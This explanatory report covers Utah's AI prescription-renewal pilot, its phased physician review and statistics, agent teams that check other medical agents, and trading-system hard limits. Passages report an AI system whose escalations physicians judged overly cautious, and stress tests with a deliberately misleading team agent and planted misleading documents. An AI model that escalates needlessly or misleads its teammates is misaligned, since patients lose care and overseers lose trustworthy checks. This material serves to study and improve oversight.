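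Before the pilot, the company's evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors included the company's two founders. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Urgent care differs importantly from renewal because someone with a sore throat has symptoms to report, while a long-term drug can become unsuitable through changes that the patient does not feel.

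### A renewal, step by step

Suppose a patient has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the list. She opens an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company. This check also stops her from collecting extra supplies through several accounts. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the system compares the name in the photograph with her verified identity. If it cannot match the name or read the prescription, it stops and gives her an email address for technical support.

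Next, the system queries Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription and dispensing records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.

The system then confirms how the patient takes the drug and what it is for, and asks whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses, and whether she has had the blood tests that the drug calls for. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the case. It escalates if the case is clinically complex, if the information conflicts, or if there are signs of a complication from the drug. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. The company arranges a telehealth appointment for escalated cases, according to the state data quoted in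 Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026).

An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy the patient chose, labeled as produced by an AI system. The pharmacist can send the renewal back to one of Doctronic's physicians.

Testers can check the early steps thoroughly because there are outside records to compare them with. The medical questions are harder to check because they depend on what the patient knows and chooses to report. Suppose a patient's cardiologist told her last week to stop taking lisinopril and prescribed nothing in its place. Surescripts may still show the old prescription as current, so unless she mentions the change, the system won't detect it or trigger an escalation rule.

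### Three phases of review

The contract reduces the physicians' role in stages:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What happens to a wrong renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | It goes through only if the physician misses it too |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | It goes to the pharmacy, and a physician may catch it later |
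| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, each month | It goes to the pharmacy, and probably no physician ever looks at it |

A pharmacist might stop a wrong renewal in any phase. In phase two, the later the review catches an error, the less it helps, but the contract sets no deadline for the review. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials say the review has to happen "soon after the prescription is issued".

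Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Fortune (2026) both reported in January that the first 250 applied to each class of drug, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reported the same in November. The signed text clearly sets the count at 250 patients in total, and that remains the legal minimum unless the state has amended it. But the contract allows the Office's director to amend the proposal in writing, and Doctronic may review more than the minimum, so the count by class is probably the one in use.

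Counting reviews by drug class requires much more review than a single count. The contract's list sorts drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and women's health, and nine classes would need 2,250 reviews before issue and 9,000 afterwards. Counting by class is also the better design, because with a single count of 250 patients across 190 drugs, physicians would see most drugs only once or twice, and some not at all.

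The pilot is probably still in phase one. Seven months after it began, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians were still reviewing renewals before they went out. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but no later report places the pilot in phase two. The contract's original 12 months ended in October 2026. The state has presumably granted the one extension allowed, of up to a year, since Nonalgorithmic described the service as open in mid-November.

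### What a clean record in each phase would support

By the rule of three, 250 cases without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. If there were still no failures by the end of phase two, after 1,250 cases, that bound would fall to 0.24%. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year could still make 240 serious mistakes a year. If the groups are counted separately, the same bounds apply to each group. For someone who takes a blood thinner, a bound for their own group is more useful than an average that includes vitamin tablets.

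The 1,250 cases should also come from the same version of the system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that reviewers have found some of its escalations too cautious. The change may well be sensible, but it alters the rule for escalating cases. The contract provides for regular updates but does not restart the count after them.

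The contract names measures for each phase, such as the share of requests that the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no required values for them. State officials wrote in April that the system must show "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase, which leaves them to decide how many errors are too many after they have seen the results.

Sampling in phase three would estimate the error rate but miss most errors. Suppose the service renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% of the renewals are wrong. A 5% sample contains 50 renewals, and the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In most months, then, reviewers would find no errors, even though ten patients had received a drug they should not have. Doubling the sample to 10% lowers the chance of finding no errors in a month to 37%. Over a year, even the 5% sample would almost certainly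 reveal a problem of this size, but it would do little for the patients affected in the meantime.

### What the 91% and 97% agreement rates measure

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months as percentages. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physician found 91% of the recommended renewals appropriate, given the information the AI had gathered. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician then reviewed the case. In total, 97% of the recommended renewals were accepted by at least one of the two physicians.

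In 1,000 typical cases, the system would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would accept 655 of them and question 65. The second would accept about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither accepted. The system would escalate the other 280 cases, and physicians would call 87 of them overly cautious escalations.

The 97% agreement rate is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. Ordinary disagreement between reviewers, which is how Fierce Healthcare explains the gap between 91% and 97%, accounts for only part of it. If each physician had objected to a random 9% of renewals, the second would have objected to about 9% of the disputed cases. The actual figure was about a third. Some of those renewals were probably doubtful, although the second physician may also have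 been influenced by seeing the first one's objection.

The state's sheet gave no counts, and a blog post on bubbles.town, *If it looks like a press release*, criticised it for giving "percentages without a denominator". On 22 October, the public radio station KUER published some counts from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the service received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns.

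Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26%, far below the 72% in the state's results. The two percentages probably have different denominators. The 72% seems to cover only cases that reached a medical decision, and many requests may have ended earlier, for instance because the drug was not on the list or the patient gave up.

If physicians reviewed 600 renewals, the 13 cases would be 2.2% of them, and the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 3.4%. These figures are close to the 3% that neither physician accepted in the first five months, and both would be higher with fewer reviews. The bounds of 1.2% and 0.24% do not apply to this record. They would require a series of renewals with no such cases, perhaps after the company had fixed whatever caused the 13.

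The pilot is accumulating evidence slowly. It completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, and at that rate it would take almost three years to reach 2,250, longer than the contract can last even with its extension. The most common drug classes would reach 250 renewals much sooner than the rest. If each class advances separately, as seems likely, the system could be renewing blood pressure drugs on its own while physicians still approve every glaucoma prescription.

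### Agreement with a physician and harm to a patient

Doctronic says its renewals have caused no adverse events. If someone had followed every patient, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of harm at 0.5% for about 600 renewals. But the contract requires the company to report only the bad outcomes it becomes aware of, and a patient who bleeds six weeks after a renewal will probably go to a hospital that doesn't know of Doctronic. Physicians also approved these renewals, at least through the summer, so the results show little about how the AI would perform alone.

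Agreement rates cannot fill this gap, because in phase one the reviewing physician judges the information the AI has gathered. Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since her last appointment and she doesn't know it. She tells the AI she has no symptoms, and it recommends renewing her blood thinner at the old dose. The physician reads the same answers and agrees. This counts as a success, although the drug may now build up in her blood and cause bleeding. Neither the AI nor the physician had a current kidney test, so their agreement is no evidence that the dose is safe. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with one another. That is a fair test of whether the AI reasons like a physician, but it doesn't reveal missing information, since two physicians who lack the same test result will also agree.

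In a letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026) raises a second problem, automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. A reviewer who sees hundreds of sensible recommendations may read the next one less carefully. Reviewers could instead decide some cases before seeing the AI's answer, and a tester could insert a few cases with known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch, but the contract requires neither step.

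Disagreement is also a poor measure of harm, because a physician can ask for a blood test without having found that the patient would have been hurt. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says that the company had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The page also mentions an outside security test that found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, and says the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

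Refusing or delaying a renewal can also hurt people. State officials cite an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. A patient who would otherwise have gone a month without blood pressure tablets may be better off with an imperfect renewal. To find out whether the pilot does more good than harm, someone would have to follow its patients for months and compare their health with that of similar patients who renew in the usual way. According to the status page, the Office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

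### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. In their letter, Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), they complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one can stay on outdated treatment for years. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which are on the pilot's list of drugs and become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

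The state refused the next day. It argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It also said that the law did not require it to consult the board, according to a statement reported in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

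The state's main argument was sound in April, but the board was concerned about the pilot's later stages, and the argument stops applying once phase two begins. The American College of Physicians accepts that physicians review renewals for now, but it objects to the next stage and wants independent evidence of safety before the AI acts alone. The state has since started an independent review, which relies on ten volunteer clinicians, and has set up a joint working group with the board.

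### Missing laboratory results and notes

Jaiswal and three colleagues made the most specific criticism of the design in an August 2026 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to Nonalgorithmic, they wrote that public materials do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They concluded: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had already addressed this problem in May, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office accepts that a full health record contains information that Surescripts lacks, such as kidney tests, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and a specialist's decision to stop a drug, but argues that ordinary care often lacks it too. Pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have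 never met, and busy clinics approve batches of requests with little individual review. The office also concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because an emergency physician can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her. Missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

The Office considered three options. It could require the patient's record or a free telehealth appointment before any renewal. It could require Doctronic to recommend one of these and write down the reason if the patient declined. Or it could change nothing. It recommended the second option because the first would add little safety, patients would be about as well protected as in several ordinary channels, and the value of the pilot's data would probably outweigh the remaining risk. It also noted that the first option would limit access for people without a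 regular physician, who make up 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate.

The claim about safety rests largely on the drug list, which the Office said already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept because the memorandum itself says that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. Nonalgorithmic points to levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, which also need blood tests to be used safely.

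The memorandum's final pages are stricter and propose removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, they propose asking patients about bleeding before each renewal and referring any "yes" to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician's visit at about day 90. For these drugs, the Office came close to the strict rule it had rejected for the list as a whole. The state later reported in slides that it had removed one drug, clarified the process for certain others and improved the requirements on records.

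### Who answers for a wrong renewal

If a physician renews a drug by mistake, the patient knows whom to complain about and sue, but in the pilot, responsibility could fall on the developer, a physician under contract, the pharmacy, the state or the patient who accepted the terms of service. The contract makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring and operating the system and preserves patients' legal remedies. But it protects the physician named on a renewal from discipline by the licensing division if that physician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. It also exempts the system from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic promises to log every decision, which would help an investigator, but the contract gives the patient no right to see the log.

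Doctronic's terms of service made the patient's position worse. According to the state's memorandum, they provided that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A renewal costs $4, so the cap would exceed $200 only for a patient who had more than 50 renewals in six months. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and its slides later listed changes to the terms. The August article still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration, but it may have been based on an older version.

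Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. This gives an injured patient someone to collect from but does not settle who was at fault. Law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled the question of fault either, mostly because nobody has brought it to them yet.

### Nolla Health's acne pilot

Utah has since used staged review for other systems. In a pilot for psychiatric drugs, physicians review the first 250 requests, and certain answers trigger escalation, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots as of October, and in its slides the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

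The pilot that began with Nolla Health on 5 October goes further than Doctronic's because the AI issues initial prescriptions, for acne. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) calls it the first state-regulated path for an AI system to do so, and says that doctors must still review every case. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

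These numbers are smaller than Doctronic's, so the evidence will be weaker. A hundred cases without a mistake would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3%, and 500 would support only the claim that it is below 0.6%. The task is also harder in one respect, because Nolla's system has to diagnose acne itself, while a renewal starts from a clinician's diagnosis and a drug the patient has already taken. But the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Most mistakes would probably irritate the skin or delay treatment for another condition, whereas wrongly renewing a blood thinner can kill. A clinic could reasonably accept a 0.6% bound for acne cream but not for a blood thinner, which is a reason to set the number of reviewed cases for each drug according to the harm a mistake could do.

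## Medical agent teams with checking agents

Having physicians read every renewal is expensive, so Utah's contract reduces their reviews in stages. Some developers of medical AI have agents check other agents instead. One agent talks to the patient or proposes a diagnosis, and a second agent checks its work and corrects it, blocks it or escalates the case to a human. Software can check every case, even where physicians would only check a sample. How much safety this adds depends on which errors a checker misses and whether the other checkers miss the same ones.

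### A main agent with specialist checkers

Hippocratic AI designed Polaris for phone calls that involve no diagnosis, such as calls to check whether patients take their tablets as prescribed. Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues explained in *Polaris* (2024) that one language model talks to the patient while specialist models follow the conversation. If a patient mentions how much of an over-the-counter painkiller she takes, the medication specialist compares the amount with the manufacturer's recommended range and passes the result to the main model, which words the reply. Another specialist decides when to bring in a human. More than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians tested the system by posing as patients, and overall they rated it about as highly as human nurses.

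Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, describe the fourth version, which has handled more than 10 million patient calls. It has over thirty supervisor models. Some advise the main model during the call, and others make it pause before a sensitive step. The company reports these error rates:

| Task | Main model alone | With the supervisors |
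|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values and vital signs | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medications | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Escalation to a human | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Appointment booking | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Recognising medical speech | 7.3% | 7.3% |

At face value, the supervisors missed about one medication error in 300. One way to get such a result is to give the checker evidence that the main model did not produce. For example, after the main model books an appointment, a checker queries the scheduling system to see whether the booking exists.

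The last row shows a limit of the design. The supervisors work from the same transcript as the main model, so if the speech software turns "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty", they all receive "fifty". The developers say that many apparent reasoning errors begin as input errors. When filling in a form, the system therefore reads drug names, dates and phone numbers back to the patient and records them only after the patient confirms them.

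Reviewers found errors in 0.1% of calls and judged none of the errors harmful. Before deployment, 6,527 clinicians had tested successive versions in 306,965 interactions, and the final version gave no advice that risked severe harm. Even if all those interactions had involved the final version, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of such advice at about one in 100,000, or 100 calls in 10 million. Company nurses and outside physicians assessed only the concerns that testers had flagged, so an error that a tester overlooked counted as correct advice. In the company's comparison table, human clinicians gave correct advice only 81% of the time, which is low enough to suggest that the test was unlike their usual work.

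The share of calls escalated to a human fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% that August. This is an improvement only if the calls that were no longer escalated didn't need a human. The error rate for escalation decisions also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%, which suggests that most of those calls didn't need one.

### Two checkers that each miss 10%

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors and two checkers examine its work, each missing 10% of them. The first checker misses 100. If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 10 errors get through, or 1%. If the second checker misses half of those 100, 50 errors get through, or 5%. If both miss the same errors, the second checker catches nothing new and all 100 get through, or 10%. Each checker has the same 10% miss rate in all three cases, so testing the checkers separately cannot show which case applies.

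Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If the checkers miss errors at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both rates at 10%, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A joint miss rate of 5% therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

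Adding checkers reduces missed errors slowly when the checkers tend to miss the same ones. If each additional checker misses half of the errors that the earlier ones let through, it takes five checkers to bring the share of missed errors below 1%, a level that two independent checkers would reach.

A checking agent can also share a blind spot with the agent that made the error, particularly if both run on the same model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had produced each answer. Each model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself.

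### How often models make the same mistake

Developers often choose models from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

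Those figures show how similar two models' wrong answers are when both fail. The two-checker calculation requires the rate at which both fail on the same case. Gorbett and colleagues measured this for 15 models that judged whether statements were true, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. For two checkers that each miss 10%, those correlations would give joint miss rates of 4.2% and 3.3%. In the data, mixing families reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements, and with another type of classifier they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered more, so a developer would usually do better to choose a more accurate checker than one from a different family.

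Voting has the same problem. If every pair of judges has correlation ρ, n judges carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on a language task and found that it was equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026).

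These measurements make independence a poor default assumption, but none of them comes from a clinic, so a hospital would still have to measure the overlap on its own cases.

### Levels of agents and harmful members

How the agents are connected also matters. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges agents in three levels modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each agent states how risky a case is, how confident it is and whether to escalate. A single vote to escalate sends the case to the next level, which can accept it or send it back with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

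The researchers compared this design with single models and other team designs on five safety tests. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role, the tiers scored 62.0% on triage decisions, against 53.2% for the model alone and 57.1% for the best rivals. On medical prompts written to provoke bad answers, the tiers responded appropriately 64.6% of the time, against 48.5% for the model alone and 60.6% for the best rival. On multiple-choice safety questions they scored 92.0%, less than a point above the best rival and well within the margin of error. An older Gemini model graded the responses to the provocative prompts, so those scores may be wrong where the grader and the agents make the same mistakes.

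Removing the first level did the most damage, and putting the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them everywhere. This makes sense because a dangerous case that the first level fails to flag never reaches the specialists. Many designers would instinctively put the cheapest model at the first level and save the best one for the hard cases.

In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) built teams of five GPT-4o agents and gave them medical requests that a safe system should handle cautiously or refuse. They then tested the effect of replacing one member with an agent instructed to mislead the rest. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 90 against the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

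| Team layout | Normal score | With a harmful member | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised: members talk to each other without a leader | 81.8 | 79.7 | 2.6% |
| Layers: each level passes its work to the next | 78.3 | 75.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised: a leader gives the verdict | 76.2 | 71.6 | 6.0% |
| Shared pool: all members read and write in one place | 75.8 | 69.2 | 8.7% |

Longer discussion made some teams worse. The drop in the centralised team grew from 6.0% after one round to 17.2% after three, while the drop in the decentralised team stayed at 2–3%. The same problem could affect any design in which checkers debate, because a checker's verdict is no longer independent once it has read a colleague's opinion. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) covered 14,400 test cases and identified ten ways in which collaboration between medical agents fails.

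Chen and colleagues also added an enforcement agent, which screens each member with a ten-item personality scale, watches suspicious members for signs such as invented data, and cuts off offenders. With this agent, every layout returned to within 3% of its normal score. But the harmful member was playing a malicious character, which the scale is designed to detect, and an agent that made honest mistakes would probably pass the screening.

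### Checking an action before it reaches the record

The strongest recent experiment put checkers where an agent writes to a medical record. In October 2026, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, had six agents do paperwork for 48 invented radiology cases, such as recording who had been told about a finding. Most cases also came in a second version, in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. Each agent worked through all versions under three arrangements, for a total of 1,638 runs:

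| Arrangement | Runs with at least one serious error |
|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a language-model checker | 13.2% |

In one case, a scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lung, and nobody had told the treating doctors. An X-ray from the day before had shown a different finding, and its report said that this finding had been passed on by phone. An agent copied that statement into the summary of the scan, which could have suggested that the doctors already knew about the clot. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the statement and asked for someone to tell the doctors about the clot.

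The rules and the language-model checker together removed about a third of the serious errors. The checker accounted for about half of that reduction. It removed a fifth of the serious errors that remained after the rules, far below the 90% detection rate in the two-checker example. The choice of agent made a larger difference. With permissions only, serious errors occurred in 7.3% of runs for the best agent and 27.1% for the worst.

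Eminovic and colleagues replaced the small checker with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the agents, but serious errors did not fall. They suggest that the remaining errors came from misleading information that looked well supported. Agents opened the misleading document equally often whether or not they then made a serious error, so they had usually read the false statement and accepted it. The checker saw the same documents and could make the same mistake.

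*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) examined how much information a checking agent needs. The study took records of agents working correctly in a simulated health record system and inserted one error into each copy, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a skipped blood test. Six language models judged 416 faulty records and the correct originals. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not tell them from the faulty ones. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it had received, false alarms fell to 7% and most errors became detectable.

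Showing the judges the agent's reasoning as well did not help overall, and it made them worse at noticing misreported values. The medically trained model MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. In nine of 40 reviewed cases where judges had passed a faulty record, the judge's explanation included the fact that a reported value contradicted the patient's record. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) found the same weakness in 15 models, which located the relevant passage in a note but gave the same verdict on the faulty and correct versions.

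Ghafouri's results also show that a second checker is more useful when it misses different errors from the first. Combining all six judges barely improved on the best one, because their errors largely overlapped. The judges' majority vote missed 13% of the faulty records, and a rule-based program missed 29%. Both missed the same record in 3% of cases, compared with about 3.8% if their misses were independent. The judges nearly always caught wrong drug or test codes, for which the program had no rule, but they often missed misreported values, 70% of which the program caught. The program raised no false alarms on the correct records, but only because Ghafouri had used it to select them, so the combination could raise more false alarms in a hospital.

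### Rare errors and false alarms

If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% are wrong, Ghafouri's best judge would flag about 85 of the 100 wrong actions and just under 3% of the correct ones, or about 260. Only a quarter of its warnings would be correct. That share would rise to 63% if 5% of the actions were wrong, and fall to about 3% if 0.1% were wrong. As an agent makes fewer errors, a smaller share of its checker's warnings are correct, even if the checker stays the same.

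The harm a false alarm does depends on who deals with it. In the radiology experiment, two thirds of the actions that safeguards blocked were actually correct, but the agents completed as many tasks as before because they could revise and resubmit. In a hospital, each unnecessary block could also take up a clinician's time, and staff who see mostly false warnings may start to dismiss them all. Even among the runs where a safeguard rightly blocked something, 24% still ended with a serious error, for example because the agent deleted only the sentence that had triggered the block.

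A checking agent can also create false confidence. Approval from thirty models could add to a physician's automation bias, but that approval is weak evidence if the models all relied on the same wrong transcript. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends testing whether collaboration between agents adds independent evidence, as well as whether it improves accuracy.

### What simulated patients can show

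Simulated patients are useful for finding failures, because testers know the right answer and can repeat a dangerous case without hurting anyone. They are less useful for estimating how often failures will happen, because nurses posing as patients can name their medicines and describe symptoms clearly, which many real patients cannot. Exam-style questions usually contain all the information needed to answer them, so they don't test whether an agent notices missing information.

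Leaving out information or actions can cause serious harm in medicine. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 real requests that physicians had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a necessary test. Teams of agents did better on this test than single general-purpose models. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested stroke treatment advice and also found that a team produced fewer omissions than a single model (24.5% against 38.5%) and less invented content (20.6% against 33.6%). Even with these gains, a physician would still need to review the team's advice.

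Developers of agent teams can fairly reply that the alternative is often no check at all. Even the overlapping pair of checkers cuts missed errors from 10% to 5%. Hippocratic AI's developers add that a single model loses track of details in a long conversation, and that engineers in other fields have always relied on redundancy. Kim, Jeong and colleagues argue that people cannot review every case consistently, so agents should decide which ones people see. Their system's accuracy on triage cases rose from 40% to 60% when clinicians gave it feedback.

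That result suggests that people catch errors the agents miss, although people have blind spots too. When Wu and colleagues gave physicians an AI assistant, the physicians did better than without one but often left out its good suggestions. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that models trained on medical texts may have absorbed the habits of thought that mislead clinicians, and concludes that hospitals must measure how much the errors of clinicians and models overlap on the same cases.

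A hospital could test whether two checkers tend to miss the same errors by giving each the same known errors separately and counting those that both miss. With 200 errors and checkers that each miss 10%, it would expect about 2 joint misses if the checkers were independent, and 10 if the second missed half of what the first missed. That difference is usually large enough to distinguish the two cases. But if only 1% of conversations contain an error, experts would have to review about 20,000 conversations to find 200 real errors. Inserting artificial errors is much cheaper, but the result depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

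## Trading algorithms and hard limits

Trading programs can send thousands of orders a second, too fast for a person or another language model to judge each one. Firms and exchanges instead rely on hard limits, which are fixed thresholds, such as a maximum order size, enforced by software outside the trading program. This software rejects any order above the limit. It only compares numbers, so each check takes a tiny fraction of a second and works the same way whether the order comes from a fixed program, a learned controller or a language model.

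Electronic markets are among the largest and longest-running multi-agent systems, and nobody designed or can test them as a whole. In the Flash Crash of 2010, programs that mostly did what their owners intended drove prices down together. In 2012, a single firm, Knight Capital, lost control of one program. Hard limits work much better against one runaway program than against a crash caused by many programs acting together.

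### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash. Their staff published the main findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the central passages of those findings and adds an analysis of the trading records.

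The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its selling program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

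High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, and other buyers absorbed some of these sales at first. Then the high-frequency traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, according to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The selling program counted all these trades as volume, although hardly any were made by traders who wanted to keep the contracts.

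A simplified calculation shows how such trading can speed up a program of this kind. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands five times within a minute, counting the first sale. Selling S contracts creates a volume of 5S, so the program sells an extra 9% of that, or 0.45S, in the next minute. Those sales create more volume, and the cycle repeats until the program is selling at 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 times, its original pace. If each contract changed hands twelve times, every contract sold would lead the program to sell another 1.08, and the pace would keep growing.

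By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000, so they could not have absorbed the order. At 2:45:28, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when stop orders, which are instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level, could trigger one another and move the price too far. For the E-mini, the limit was 6 index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders but not trade. An auction then set the reopening price. The price stabilised and soon began to recover.

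The pause did not cover individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

The crash may have happened without any program malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues found no change in how the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices during the crash, so a supervisor who compared each of their programs with its normal behaviour might have seen nothing wrong. The role of the selling program is more disputed. The data company Nanex argued that it never sent orders that would execute immediately, while other researchers found that half of its orders were of that kind. In 2015, US authorities also charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and the CFTC said these had contributed to the imbalance.

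### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. It used a router called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), reconstructs how the router failed.

SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had switched Power Peg on.

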